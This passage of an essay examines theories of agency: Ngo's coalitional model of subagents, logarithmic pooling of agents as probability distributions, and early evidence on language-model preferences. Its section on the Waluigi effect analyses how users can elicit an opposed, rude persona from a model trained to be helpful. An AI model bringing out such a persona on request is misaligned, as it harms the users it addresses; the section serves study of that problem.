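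Ngo correctly argues that rational subagents won't bid more than they expect to receive, but they may bid less. If a plan is worth 0.6 and its best rival bids 0.4, the subagent behind it can bid 0.41 and keep the difference. In Oesterheld and colleagues' main construction, the auction includes every efficiently computable hypothesis, so an honest hypothesis can always outbid one that underbids. Maya may have only a handful of subagents, in which case her auction wouldn't fully meet Ngo's standard of incentive compatibility.

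### A ballot for values

No later event will prove that Maya should have valued a holiday more than a shop, so a prediction market about values would have nothing to pay out on. Ngo therefore expects subagents to settle values by voting. He draws on *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), which considers how someone should act when they are unsure which moral theory is right. It imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote, expecting each option's chance of winning to equal its share of the vote. Such a vote would be equivalent to a *random ballot*, which means drawing one ballot at random and choosing the option marked on it.

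Ordinary voting rules run into a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose three equally large groups have the following preferences.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Shop | Stall | Holiday |
| Group 2 | Stall | Holiday | Shop |
| Group 3 | Holiday | Shop | Stall |

Two thirds of the voters prefer the shop to the stall, two thirds prefer the stall to the holiday, and two thirds prefer the holiday to the shop, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking either makes one voter a dictator or, for some set of rankings, gives an inconsistent result, overrules a unanimous preference, or makes the group's ranking of two options depend on how people rank a third. A random ballot avoids the theorem because it doesn't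 produce a ranking. In this example, it gives each option a one-third chance of being chosen.

It also encourages compromise, because even a small group has some chance of getting its way. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira's parliament of 100 delegates is choosing her dinner. Forty care only about human welfare and want pork pie. Thirty also care about pigs and want linguine with clams, ten care about all animals and want lentil curry, and twenty forbid only pork. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, since nobody strongly objects to it, though the example isn't detailed enough to prove this.

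Ngo's summary omits that Newberry and Ord want the delegates to bargain as if a lottery will decide, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Choosing by most votes prevents Kira from acting on a view that she finds very implausible. Because the delegates are imaginary, Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they don't know the real rule. But subagents that learn from experience would notice that the largest group always wins, and a majority would stop offering compromises. A real coalition would therefore have to hold the lottery and sometimes accept a result that almost none of its members wanted. Ngo also concedes that subagents might begin with extreme demands to win larger concessions.

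Sometimes a group can divide its resources instead. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses splitting donations between charities in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend them. Maya could split a donation this way, but not a decision about whether to open a shop.

### One decision through all three mechanisms

Ngo doesn't specify exactly how the market, auction and ballot fit together, but they could work as in this example. Maya has to decide what to do with her savings this year. The part of her that wants a shop has 50% of the votes, the part that wants a holiday has 30%, and a cautious part has 20%. Their utilities are as follows.

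| Outcome | Shop part | Holiday part | Cautious part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own shop | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Long holiday | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Savings untouched | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Profitable stall and a short holiday | 7 | 7 | 0 |

If each part votes for its favourite, the shop part expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the holiday part expects 0.3 × 10 = 3. If they both vote for the stall and a short holiday instead, each expects 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. They make the deal, so the final vote is 80% for the stall and a short holiday, and 20% for leaving the savings untouched.

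The subagents then use the betting market to predict how well different plans would work. Their bets imply that a stall would have a 75% chance of making a profit at the Saturday market and a 60% chance at the station. Bets about a location are refunded if Maya doesn't choose it.

Ngo suggests scoring a plan by how far its outcome is from the result of the vote. In one simple version, the reward is the vote share of the outcome that occurs. A profitable stall with a short holiday then scores 0.8, untouched savings score 0.2, and an unprofitable stall, which nobody voted for, scores 0.

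| Plan | Chance of success | Reward for success | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall at the Saturday market | 75% | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Stall at the station | 60% | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Leave the savings untouched | 100% | 0.2 | 0.20 |

If every subagent bids what it expects to receive, the one backing the Saturday market wins with a bid of 0.60, and Maya rents a stall there. That subagent gains 0.20 if the stall is profitable and loses 0.60 if it isn't, so it breaks even on average.

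The scoring rule can change which plan Maya should choose. Ngo mentions comparing the vote with either the actual or the expected outcome. Suppose Maya could guarantee a profitable stall, or could toss a biased coin that gives her the stall 80% of the time and otherwise leaves her savings untouched. Judged by actual outcomes, the guaranteed stall is better, because it scores 0.8 and the coin averages 0.68. But the coin's expected outcome matches the vote exactly, so Maya should toss the coin if plans are judged by expected outcomes. If she used the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the vote to the plan's expected outcome, every plan with any chance of losing money would get an infinitely bad score, because nobody voted for losing money.

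### Do the two paths meet?

Ngo's central hypothesis is that expected utility maximizers who bargain over decision procedures would often end up with something like this combination of market, auction and ballot. The coalition's beliefs would be its market prices, and its goals would be the result of its vote. It could then trade and vote inside a larger coalition, as Maya's company might in a trade association, so parts and wholes could be the same type of object.

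Critch's result, in which coalition members gain influence when they predict well, supports only the market model. His agents still maximize a weighted sum of utilities, without holding auctions or votes. They also agree on a complete policy in advance, which Ngo considers unrealistic.

Because the hypothesis covers only "many cases", a single counterexample wouldn't refute it. A proof that bargaining usually has a different outcome would be much stronger evidence against it. Such a proof might show, for example, that agents that can't foresee their decisions or verify each other's honesty usually choose a leader or permanently divide up responsibilities. The hypothesis would also be doubtful if the three mechanisms were incentive-compatible separately but not together.

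Bargaining might not have a single possible outcome either. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents playing against each other can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself by a fixed choice. They can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, but they can also settle on a pattern in which one gains far more than the other. If Ngo's subagents behave this way, we need some further principle to predict which coalition they will form.

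### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that compares plans has to evaluate some that it won't carry out, which is difficult if it can also predict its own actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It should take the $10. But if it is already certain that it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero, so calculating what it would get given that it takes the $10 means dividing zero by zero.

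Logical proofs can make things worse. Suppose the agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to a larger amount than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore reason as follows:

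1. If there is a proof of P, I will find it and take the $5.
2. I will then get $5, so the first half of P will be true. I won't take the $10, so the second half will be true as well.
3. So if there is a proof of P, P is true.

By *Löb's theorem*, anyone who can prove "if there is a proof of P, P is true" can also prove P. So there is a proof of P, and thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because with enough time it finds the proof and takes the $5.

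*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains how a prediction market can make a similar mistake. Suppose a trader with most of the market's money bets that the $10 would turn out to be worthless, and the bet counts only if the agent takes the $10. The agent believes the market price and takes the $5. Because the agent didn't take the $10, the bet is cancelled, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time.

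The agent could occasionally choose at random, which would expose the false price. But a random choice could be disastrous, and it can have different effects from a deliberate one. For example, a supplier might give Maya a discount because it predicts that she will stay loyal. If she buys from a rival once at random, she keeps the discount, so she doesn't learn what would happen if she became the kind of customer who switches.

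Ngo suggests having one subagent calculate the value of taking the $5 and another the value of taking the $10. The agent then solves the problem if and only if the subagents reason about each other in the right way. He hopes a scale-free theory could explain what the right way is, but doesn't claim to have the answer.

The auction offers a partial solution. Let the $10 be a reward of 1 and the $5 a reward of 0.5. The subagent for the $10 can keep promising 1 and receiving 1, while the subagent for the $5 loses wealth if it promises more than 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option is easy to identify and guarantees a certain reward, their agent will eventually average at least that reward. So the agent takes the $10 almost every time. It doesn't need to know what it would have received for the other choice, because only the chosen action gets a reward.

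However, the guarantee holds only in the long run, so it doesn't help an agent that makes the choice only once. The agent also has to keep testing hypotheses that predict a higher payoff than it expects. This is fine with banknotes, but a single test could ruin the agent if it involves signing a bad lease.

The auction also works only if subagents can disagree with the betting market. In Maya's decision, the subagents based their bids on its prices. A wealthy subagent that disliked the Saturday market could use refundable bets to push the price for that plan down to 10%. If the subagent backing the plan believed the price, it would lower its bid from 0.60 to 0.08 and Maya would choose the station. The bets would then be refunded, so nobody would lose anything on the false price. To prevent this, the backer has to be free to bid on its own forecast. But then the betting market's prices aren't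 the only beliefs that guide the coalition, so it's less clear what the coalition believes.

### What makes a bargain binding?

Subagents can benefit from a bargain only if they keep it. In an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo assumes that goals act like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. In his account, these goals bargain with another goal, which is to make the whole agent more systematic. Outside incentives influence the bargaining but don't dominate it. He concedes that all of this is speculative.

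Suppose a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven learns that souls don't exist. They could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into a wish to avoid suffering while alive. Ngo expects old goals to keep some influence over such changes through earlier agreements, just as his own childhood goals still influence him. But nobody outside the agent enforces these agreements, and a later self may find they rest on a serious mistake.

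He tentatively answers that someone who breaks their past self's commitments gives their future self a reason to break the ones they make now. This might sustain a convention of keeping promises to oneself, but he presents the idea as something to investigate. A coalition can also become slow and dysfunctional if every subagent has a say in every decision. Clear areas of responsibility would help. Occasionally reorganizing the subagents might also help, though they may not trust a reorganization imposed from above.

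### Wyeth's objections

Wyeth's debate with Ngo began with the question of where the subagents end. If every agent is made up of agents, the division never stops, and it isn't clear why a brick made of cooperating molecules wouldn't count as an agent too. Ngo replied that the division stops at subagents with very simple tasks. A subagent for picking up a cup might have utility 1 if Maya is holding the cup within a second, 0 if she isn't, and −10 if she knocks it over. This task needs so little planning that maximizing utility is almost the same as following a rule of thumb. These simplest subagents give the theory a starting point, but its claim about coalitions doesn't apply to them.

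Wyeth also pointed out that a simple chess engine can search ahead and score positions with a fixed formula, without any subagents. Veness and colleagues' approximation of AIXI is more flexible, since it learns many different games, but it also keeps its beliefs separate from its reward and has no subagents. So an agent doesn't have to be a coalition, even to learn some new tasks.

Ngo replied that an agent needs a coalition when it can't plan well enough to take everything into account. The chess engine Stockfish can ignore every rule of thumb about good chess because it has calculated so many possible continuations. Maya can't plan her life that thoroughly. One part of her might invent a complicated plan to finance the shop with three loans. Another part might not understand the plan well enough to find a mistake in it, but might have learned that clever schemes usually end badly. A coalition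 lets the second part object without first explaining its concerns in financial terms. Ngo compares forcing both parts to use a single set of concepts to merging political factions, which usually means ignoring something that one of them cared about.

He expects coalitions and AIXI-like agents to converge in the limit of perfect planning, but he thinks this limit lies well beyond superintelligence and considers coalitions the better model until then. The coalition model plausibly explains why people have conflicting heuristics, but the AIXI approximation works without subagents, at least in simple games, even though it is far from perfect planning.

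A whole with real subagents may also behave like a single agent. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms that specialize in jobs such as floating, stinging and digesting, and can't survive alone, but most people would mistake it for a jellyfish. Wyeth sees it as another case of well-integrated parts becoming mechanical components rather than agents. Ngo's theory would make a difference only if the subagents negotiated over separate goals and the result differed from what an expected utility maximizer would do. Ngo didn't respond to the biological examples because he thought his and Wyeth's intuitions were too far apart to resolve in writing. The man o' war is compatible with a weaker theory in which some agents have much more internal conflict than others.

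Wyeth argued that coalitions may be unstable, since the subagents could choose a leader at random and become a single utility maximizer. Ngo replied that this would be far from the Pareto frontier, and that countries that become dictatorships tend to lose out to countries that don't. Another reader doubted that this pattern will last, because democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century and AI could make dictatorships competitive again by replacing human workers.

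Ngo's reply works for Maya's subagents because they have a good compromise. It gives each of them a utility of 5.6, while a random leader gives the shop part an expected utility of 5 and the holiday part 3. But when no good compromise exists, as with the paperclips and staples, a random leader may be the best the subagents can do. Without bargaining, a random ballot also picks a new leader at random for every decision. So the ballot protects a coalition from rule by a single member only if its members can find compromises and keep to them.

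Wyeth said he would find Ngo's view plausible if it described only the internal structure of agents that, from the outside, approximately maximize expected utility. Ngo rejected this interpretation. He thinks we don't yet know what such an approximation would mean for realistic agents, because the standard theory doesn't describe how agents learn new concepts.

Wyeth later partly changed his mind. After talking to Ngo and others and reading more, he wrote that he was increasingly convinced that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of intelligence. He was less confident that an agent inside our universe can ever include the truth among its hypotheses, and he saw more value in methods that combine experts who each understand only part of the world. Garrabrant's market is an extreme example. But he still wasn't convinced that coalitional agency was the right direction. These positions seem consistent,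 since his reasons concern how agents form beliefs, not whether they consist of subagents that bargain over goals.

### Choosing whom to listen to

One of Ngo's readers thinks a theory of agency doesn't need to build in subagents. A single agent could choose to listen to others, meaning it would commit to using their answers before knowing them. For example, Maya could decide to follow her accountant's advice about the lease, whatever it turns out to be. An agent that listened to enough others could behave exactly as their coalition would want, so the theory would only have to explain how an individual should choose whom to listen to.

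This describes the accountant well, since she has no power over the lease except what Maya gives her. It is less convincing for the part of Maya that wants a holiday, which can get her to book a flight even if she never decided to listen to it.

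## Agents as probability distributions that combine

Coalitional agency describes how subagents might reach decisions, but it has no formula for deriving what a coalition wants from what its members want. Ngo has since developed one with Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor of the University of Chicago. Their 2026 paper, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represents every agent, whether a subagent or a coalition, as a probability distribution and combines these distributions with a single operation.

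### From members to a group

Suppose Alice and Bob each own a bakery that picks one loaf of the day. Alice picks sourdough 90% of the time, rye 9% and white 1%. Bob picks sourdough 90% of the time, rye 1% and white 9%. The model represents each of them only by these percentages. As in active inference, an agent's distribution describes both what it predicts and what it favours, and the agent acts by drawing an outcome from it.

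An agent's *welfare* from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Alice's welfare is ln 0.90 = −0.11 from sourdough, −2.41 from rye and −4.61 from white. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximize the average log probability of the training text.

Now Alice and Bob merge. *Logarithmic pooling* multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome, after raising each to the power of that member's weight:

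P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the results to add up to 1 as well. With equal weights, sourdough gets √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.90, and rye and white each get √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03. Dividing by the total, 0.96, gives 93.75%, 3.125% and 3.125%. *Linear pooling* instead takes a weighted average of the probabilities, which gives 90%, 5% and 5%.

Logarithmic pooling amounts to averaging the members' welfare functions and turning the result back into a distribution. The average is a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but the group doesn't maximize it. A maximizer would bake sourdough every day, whereas the merged bakery bakes something else one day in sixteen. Many neural networks end by adding up scores for each outcome and exponentiating the totals, so the contributions of different components to those scores combine by logarithmic pooling.

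Logarithmic and linear pooling differ most when one member thinks an outcome is very unlikely. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives an outcome a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 50%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is about 3%, while the linear pool would be about 25%. A member can veto an outcome by giving it probability zero under logarithmic pooling, but not under linear pooling.

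Logarithmic pooling also gives the same result whether agents update on new evidence before or after pooling. If the rye flour runs out, Alice and Bob could each rule out rye and then pool, or pool first and then rule it out. Logarithmic pooling gives sourdough 96.8% in both cases. Linear pooling gives 94.9% if they update first and 94.7% if they pool first. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), logarithmic pooling is the only rule for which the order never matters, among rules that set the group's probability for each outcome from the members' probabilities for that outcome. But the order doesn't matter for linear pooling either if its weights shift towards whoever predicted better, as in Critch and Russell's result.

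### When every member gains

A member's *welfare gap* is its expected welfare under the group's distribution minus its expected welfare under its own:

Δᵢ = E_P[ln Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[ln Pᵢ]

A group is *unanimously compositional* if no member's gap is negative, and strictly so if every gap is positive.

| | Sourdough | Rye | White | Alice's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.358 |
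| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.318 |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.445 |

Under logarithmic pooling, Alice gets white bread more often than she would alone, but she gains more from the extra sourdough than she loses from the extra white bread. Bob's numbers are the same with rye and white swapped, so both gain 0.040. Lee and colleagues prove that when there are at least three outcomes, groups of any size can gain like this with any weights, as long as no member has all the weight. Their proof uses groups much like Alice and Bob, whose members share a favourite but each have a different second choice.

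Linear pooling can't do this. To see why, we can rewrite the gap as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − D(P‖Pᵢ)

where H is entropy and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An average of different distributions is more spread out than those distributions are on average, so its entropy is higher than the average of theirs. The divergence is never negative. The weighted average of the members' gaps is therefore below zero, and at least one member must lose.

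With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling fails as well. In that case, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, it averages the members' log-odds, so the group's probability x lies between theirs. The gap becomes

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × ln[xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the member's own probability. Suppose the bakery sells only sourdough and rye.

| Alice's chance of sourdough | Bob's chance of sourdough | Logarithmic pool | Alice's gap | Bob's gap |
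|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 79% | +0.08 | −0.25 |
| 30% | 90% | 66% | −0.31 | −0.52 |

A member gains only if the group chooses that member's favourite outcome more often than the member would alone. If the group's probability for each outcome lies between its members' probabilities, the group can't do this for the member who already gives that outcome the highest probability.

So whether Alice and Bob gain can depend on how the outcomes are listed. If they record only "sourdough" and "something else", both assign 90% and 10%, the pooled distribution is the same, and the gain of 0.040 disappears. Linear pooling gives consistent answers when outcomes are merged, but logarithmic pooling doesn't, and *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no fixed formula can pass both this test and the one with the rye flour. This is awkward for a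 scale-free theory because head office usually describes the world more coarsely than a single bakery does, so the two could disagree about whether the bakery benefits from belonging to the company.

The failure with two outcomes also depends on equating welfare with log probability. Lee and colleagues begin with a more general definition in which an agent's welfare can be separate from its distribution. Suppose Alice bakes sourdough 90% of the time but would rather bake rye, while Bob bakes rye 90% of the time but would rather bake sourdough. Their pooled distribution is 50% of each, so both get what they want more often. It isn't very convincing to model something as an agent if it usually does the opposite of what it wants, but the model needs this separation to represent Maya and head office, who share their utilities but disagree about Saturday.

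### A gain that needs no partner

Since the divergence is never negative, a member can gain only if the group's distribution has lower entropy than its own, meaning that the group is more predictable than the member was. Alice could make her own distribution more predictable without Bob. Squaring her probabilities and rescaling them would raise sourdough to 99% and her expected welfare to −0.129. Baking sourdough every day would give −0.105, the highest value possible. In one of their proofs, Lee and colleagues use the fact that any agent whose probabilities aren't all equal gains by sharpening them. By the model's standard, Alice's original distribution was a mistake, and merging with Bob partly corrects it.

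Appealing to training doesn't remove this problem. During training, the text is fixed and the model adjusts its probabilities, so it does best by matching the true frequencies. In the welfare gap, Alice's probabilities are fixed and the outcomes change. Training is a reason to use a logarithm, but it doesn't reward a model for making its favourite outcomes more common.

Active inference, which inspired the model, can give the opposite answer. If Alice's percentages are a target distribution and she sees directly which loaf was baked, her expected free energy is the divergence between the loaves she gets and the loaves she wants. It is 0 when she works alone and 0.041 in the merged bakery. By this measure, no agent could gain by joining a group. The answer seems to depend on what the 9% for rye means. If Alice likes some variety, she should stay out of the merger, but if she wants sourdough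 every day and sometimes fails to make it, a more predictable bakery is an improvement.

### The tension with random ballots

Linear pooling gives the same results as choosing a member at random and doing what that member would have done. A random ballot does the same if everyone votes for their favourite, and Ngo had earlier used such ballots to settle what a coalition values. Lee and colleagues call linear pooling a random dictatorship and consider groups based on it inherently unstable. Ngo therefore helped prove that, by this measure of welfare, his earlier procedure leaves at least one member worse off than if they had acted alone.

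The conflict is less serious than it looks because the theorem applies only when members vote according to their original preferences, whereas Ngo's subagents bargain before they vote.

The two proposals also measure gains from different starting points. The welfare gap compares membership with having complete control. The part of Maya that wants a shop would get one if it controlled everything, so it loses under any compromise. This comparison makes sense for Alice and Bob, who had their own bakeries, but no part of Maya could ever have controlled her alone. For parts of one mind, it seems better to compare membership with what would happen if they failed to agree, as Nash's bargaining solution does.

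Logarithmic pooling is not an obvious replacement for the ballot either, because it rewards exaggeration. If Alice claims she would bake sourdough 99.8% of the time and each of the others 0.1%, her true expected welfare in the merged bakery rises from −0.318 to −0.157. A procedure that meets Ngo's standard of incentive compatibility would have to prevent this.

### Zooming in and out

Suppose Alice is the logarithmic pool of two equally weighted parts. She has half the weight in the merged bakery, so each part has a quarter. If we pool her parts directly with Bob, we get the same distribution for the bakery, because raising a number to the power ½ twice is the same as raising it to the power ¼. The same rule therefore relates Alice's parts to Alice, Alice to the bakery, and the bakery to a trade association. Parts and wholes are the same type of object, as Kulveit requires, and the law for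 combining them also holds at smaller scales, as Ngo requires. Linear pooling has this property too.

Any agent that gives every outcome some probability can also be divided into as many distinct parts as we like. For two equally weighted parts, we can choose any distribution Q for one and give the other a distribution proportional to P²/Q. For instance, we could say that one part of Alice wants white bread 90% of the time, rye 9% and sourdough 1%. The formula then gives a second part that wants sourdough 99.9% of the time, and together they behave exactly like Alice. Lee and colleagues prove that we can also specify several parts in advance, as long as we leave at least two others unspecified.

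This makes the theory very general, but also means we can't identify Alice's parts from her behaviour, just as we can't identify a unique utility function from behaviour alone. Requiring every part to gain would rule out many decompositions, but it wouldn't leave a unique one, because we can change the parts slightly in ways that cancel out, and if the changes are small enough, every part still gains.

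Gains don't carry over from one level to the next either. Suppose one of Alice's parts avoids white bread and the other likes it.

| | Sourdough | Rye | White | Welfare alone | Welfare in the merged bakery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.358 | −0.318 |
| Part that avoids white | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.01% | −0.306 | −0.452 |
| Part that likes white | 45.2% | 4.5% | 50.3% | −0.845 | −0.862 |

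Alice gains from the merger, but both of her parts lose. Lee and colleagues prove that in any group where every member gains, we can split a member so that at least one of its parts loses, without changing what the group does. This is probably the theory's most important limit. The rule for combining agents holds at every level, but mutual gain, which is supposed to make a group stable, can hold for a company's departments but fail for the people in them. Mutual gain does carry over to parts similar enough to Alice. Lee and colleagues leave open what other conditions would guarantee it.

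If every member of a group gains, some members must differ substantially from the group's distribution. When all the members are close to it, their gains and losses cancel out in the weighted average, to a first approximation, so if some gain, others lose. Copying a distribution and changing each copy slightly therefore doesn't produce a stable group.

Some agents can't form such a group. Suppose three bakers each have a different favourite loaf, which they pick 90% of the time, and they pick each of the other two loaves 5% of the time. Each baker gains only if the group makes their favourite more than 90% of the time, and the group can't do that for three loaves at once, whatever the weights. With equal weights, the group makes each loaf a third of the time, and every baker's welfare falls from −0.39 to −2.03.

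This could help distinguish a real composite agent from several agents who happen to be in the same place, a problem Kulveit left open. On this account, all the members of a real composite agent gain. The three bakers fail this test, and Alice and Bob pass it. But the test doesn't detect Kulveit's cults, because members who want exactly what the cult wants have a welfare gap of zero.

The last of these results is that if we can split a group's distribution into members who all gain, we can do the same for every distribution sufficiently close to it. The proof multiplies each member's probability for an outcome by the ratio of the group's new probability to its old one, and then rescales. The adjusted members pool to the new distribution, and for small changes their gains stay positive. A composite agent therefore remains one after a small enough change in its behaviour, although the result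 allows its members to change too.

### Strengthening Luigi

Lee and colleagues apply the model to the *Waluigi effect*, in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier for users to bring out the opposite behaviour. The effect is named after the spiteful rival of Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's video games. In the model, "Luigi" is a benevolent component of an agent and "Waluigi" is a component opposed to it.

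Suppose Maya's company has a chatbot whose replies are polite, blunt or rude. It has three components.

| Component | Weight | Polite | Blunt | Rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi | 20% | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Waluigi | 20% | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Neutral | 60% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Luigi and Waluigi cancel out, so each kind of reply has a probability of one third. The company now raises Luigi's weight to 30%. Since the weights have to add up to 100%, the weight of at least one other component has to fall.

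| Luigi | Waluigi | Neutral | Polite | Blunt | Rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 40.2% | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

If the chatbot's behaviour isn't allowed to change at all, only the last row is possible, and Waluigi has to gain as much weight as Luigi.

The theorem extends this reasoning to small changes. Let vᵢ(o) be the log probability that component i gives outcome o, minus its average under the chatbot's distribution. Here v is (1, 0, −1) for Luigi, (−1, 0, 1) for Waluigi and zero for the neutral component. When the weights change by small amounts Δβᵢ, the log probability of each outcome changes by approximately

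ΔL(o) ≈ Σ Δβᵢ vᵢ(o)

We measure the size of the overall change by the square root of the average of ΔL², and require it to be at most ε. A component is *aligned* with Luigi if its v has a covariance of at least zero with Luigi's, and opposed if the covariance is negative. If Luigi's weight rises by δ, taking the covariance of ΔL with Luigi's v gives approximately

δ · Var(v_Luigi) + Σ Δβⱼ · Cov(vⱼ, v_Luigi) ≤ ε · SD(v_Luigi)

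where the sum runs over the other components and SD is the standard deviation. If δ · SD(v_Luigi) is greater than ε, Luigi's term alone is too large, so another term has to be negative. Either an opposed component has gained weight or an aligned one has lost some. In the example, SD(v_Luigi) is 0.82. With a limit of ε = 0.05 and an increase of 10 percentage points for Luigi, Waluigi has to gain at least about 4 points.

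### How much does the limit assume?

The inequality is correct, but most of the conclusion comes from the limit on how much the model's overall behaviour can change. If we strengthen a helpful persona by more than that limit, something has to cancel the excess. But people who strengthen a helpful persona usually want the model to behave differently.

Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for small changes is about half the square of the size defined above. But they can use all the change this permits to make the model more polite. For example, raising Luigi's weight by 3 points and lowering Waluigi's by 3 stays within the limit of 0.05. The mathematics doesn't require them to raise Luigi's weight so much that Waluigi's has to rise too.

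Lee and colleagues also justify the limit with their robustness theorem, which shows that a distribution close enough to the original can still be split into members who all gain. But that theorem allows the members to change, and here only their weights change. A distribution can also preserve mutual gain without being close to the original. The calculation doesn't depend on mutual gain anyway. None of the chatbot's components gains from belonging to it, because no agent can gain from a group that makes every outcome equally likely.

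Even with the limit in place, Waluigi need not gain weight when Luigi does, because an aligned component could lose weight instead. If the chatbot had two polite personas, for example, one could replace the other. Lee and colleagues try to rule this out in a special case, where Waluigi is the only opposed component and no aligned component loses weight, and they conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise. But their definition of "aligned" includes neutral components, so only Waluigi can lose weight when Luigi gains it. Waluigi's weight would then have to fall, which would break the limit, so the conditions can't all be true. The special case works only if a neutral component can lose weight, as in the last row of the table.

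The theorem also does not fully explain the Waluigi effect, which concerns how easily a user can make a language model rude. In the last row, Waluigi has more weight, but rude replies are no more common than before. The mathematical model describes a single moment and does not represent what the user writes. To explain the effect, it would need to describe how prompts change the components' weights.

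### Bringing out Waluigi in order to suppress it

Lee and colleagues also argue that developers can reduce harmful behaviour more by first bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it than by strengthening Luigi alone. Let A be a set of harmful outcomes, and let g be 1 − P(A) for outcomes in A and −P(A) for all others. When the log probabilities change by a small amount ΔL, the probability of A changes by approximately the covariance of ΔL with g. If the size of ΔL is limited, P(A) therefore falls most when ΔL points in the direction opposite to g, or as close to it as the available components permit.

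In the chatbot, Luigi and Waluigi are exact opposites, so changing their weights can only shift probability along the line from polite to rude. With ε = 0.1, this can reduce rude replies by at most about 4.1 percentage points. Suppose the developers bring out a new component that favours rude replies equally over the other two kinds, with v proportional to (−1, −1, 2), which is exactly the direction of g. By shifting the weights in the opposite direction, they can reduce rude replies by about 4.7 points with the same ε.

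The calculation is right, but it doesn't show that the new component has to be harmful. A component that avoids rudeness and has no preference between polite and blunt replies, with v proportional to (1, 1, −2), would allow the same reduction, because developers can move along the same line in either direction. The chatbot's original Waluigi would add nothing, since it only mirrors Luigi. The theorem requires a new direction that is correlated with harm. Lee and colleagues compare a developer who has an extra direction with one who doesn't, and the first does better because they have more options.

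The comparison also ignores the side effects of bringing Waluigi out. Training a chatbot to be rude changes its behaviour, which could use up some of the allowance or have other bad effects, yet both strategies start from the same chatbot with the same ε. Lee and colleagues conclude that strengthening Luigi alone is less efficient in practice, but the proof doesn't support this.

They use "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for parts of a probability model, and don't claim to have found a corresponding mechanism in any particular language model. Infinitely many decompositions fit the same outputs, so evidence of a real Waluigi would have to come from inside the model or from how its behaviour changes across many different prompts.

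## Do language models behave like single agents with goals?

Language models are convenient for testing these theories because researchers can ask a small model and a large one the same question hundreds of times each and see what changes with capability. The theories lead us to expect different changes.

If the coherence argument is right, more capable models should have more consistent preferences, until a single utility function describes nearly all their choices. Active inference implies that agents seek information for its own sake. In *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, an essay from around the end of 2022, Roman Leventov argues that it also implies agents get better at predicting themselves as they develop. Ngo's coalitional agency suggests that conflict between goals will persist, since he expects coalitions to turn into utility maximizers only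 well beyond superintelligence. But a coalition that has settled its disputes could look consistent from outside, so consistent preferences alone wouldn't refute him. Lee and colleagues' pooling model has no variable for capability, so it makes no prediction on this question.

### Preferences in forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open-source and five proprietary models to choose between two outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

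They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Models don't always repeat themselves, so each outcome x gets a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means 0.7 apart and variances of ¼ each, the model should pick the better one 84% of the time.

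This is a demanding test, because a list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs and the utility model has only 1,000 adjustable numbers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved steadily as language models got larger. They also measured how often preferences among three outcomes were circular. Choosing by coin toss would produce circular preferences a quarter of the time, but the largest models had them less than 1% of the time.

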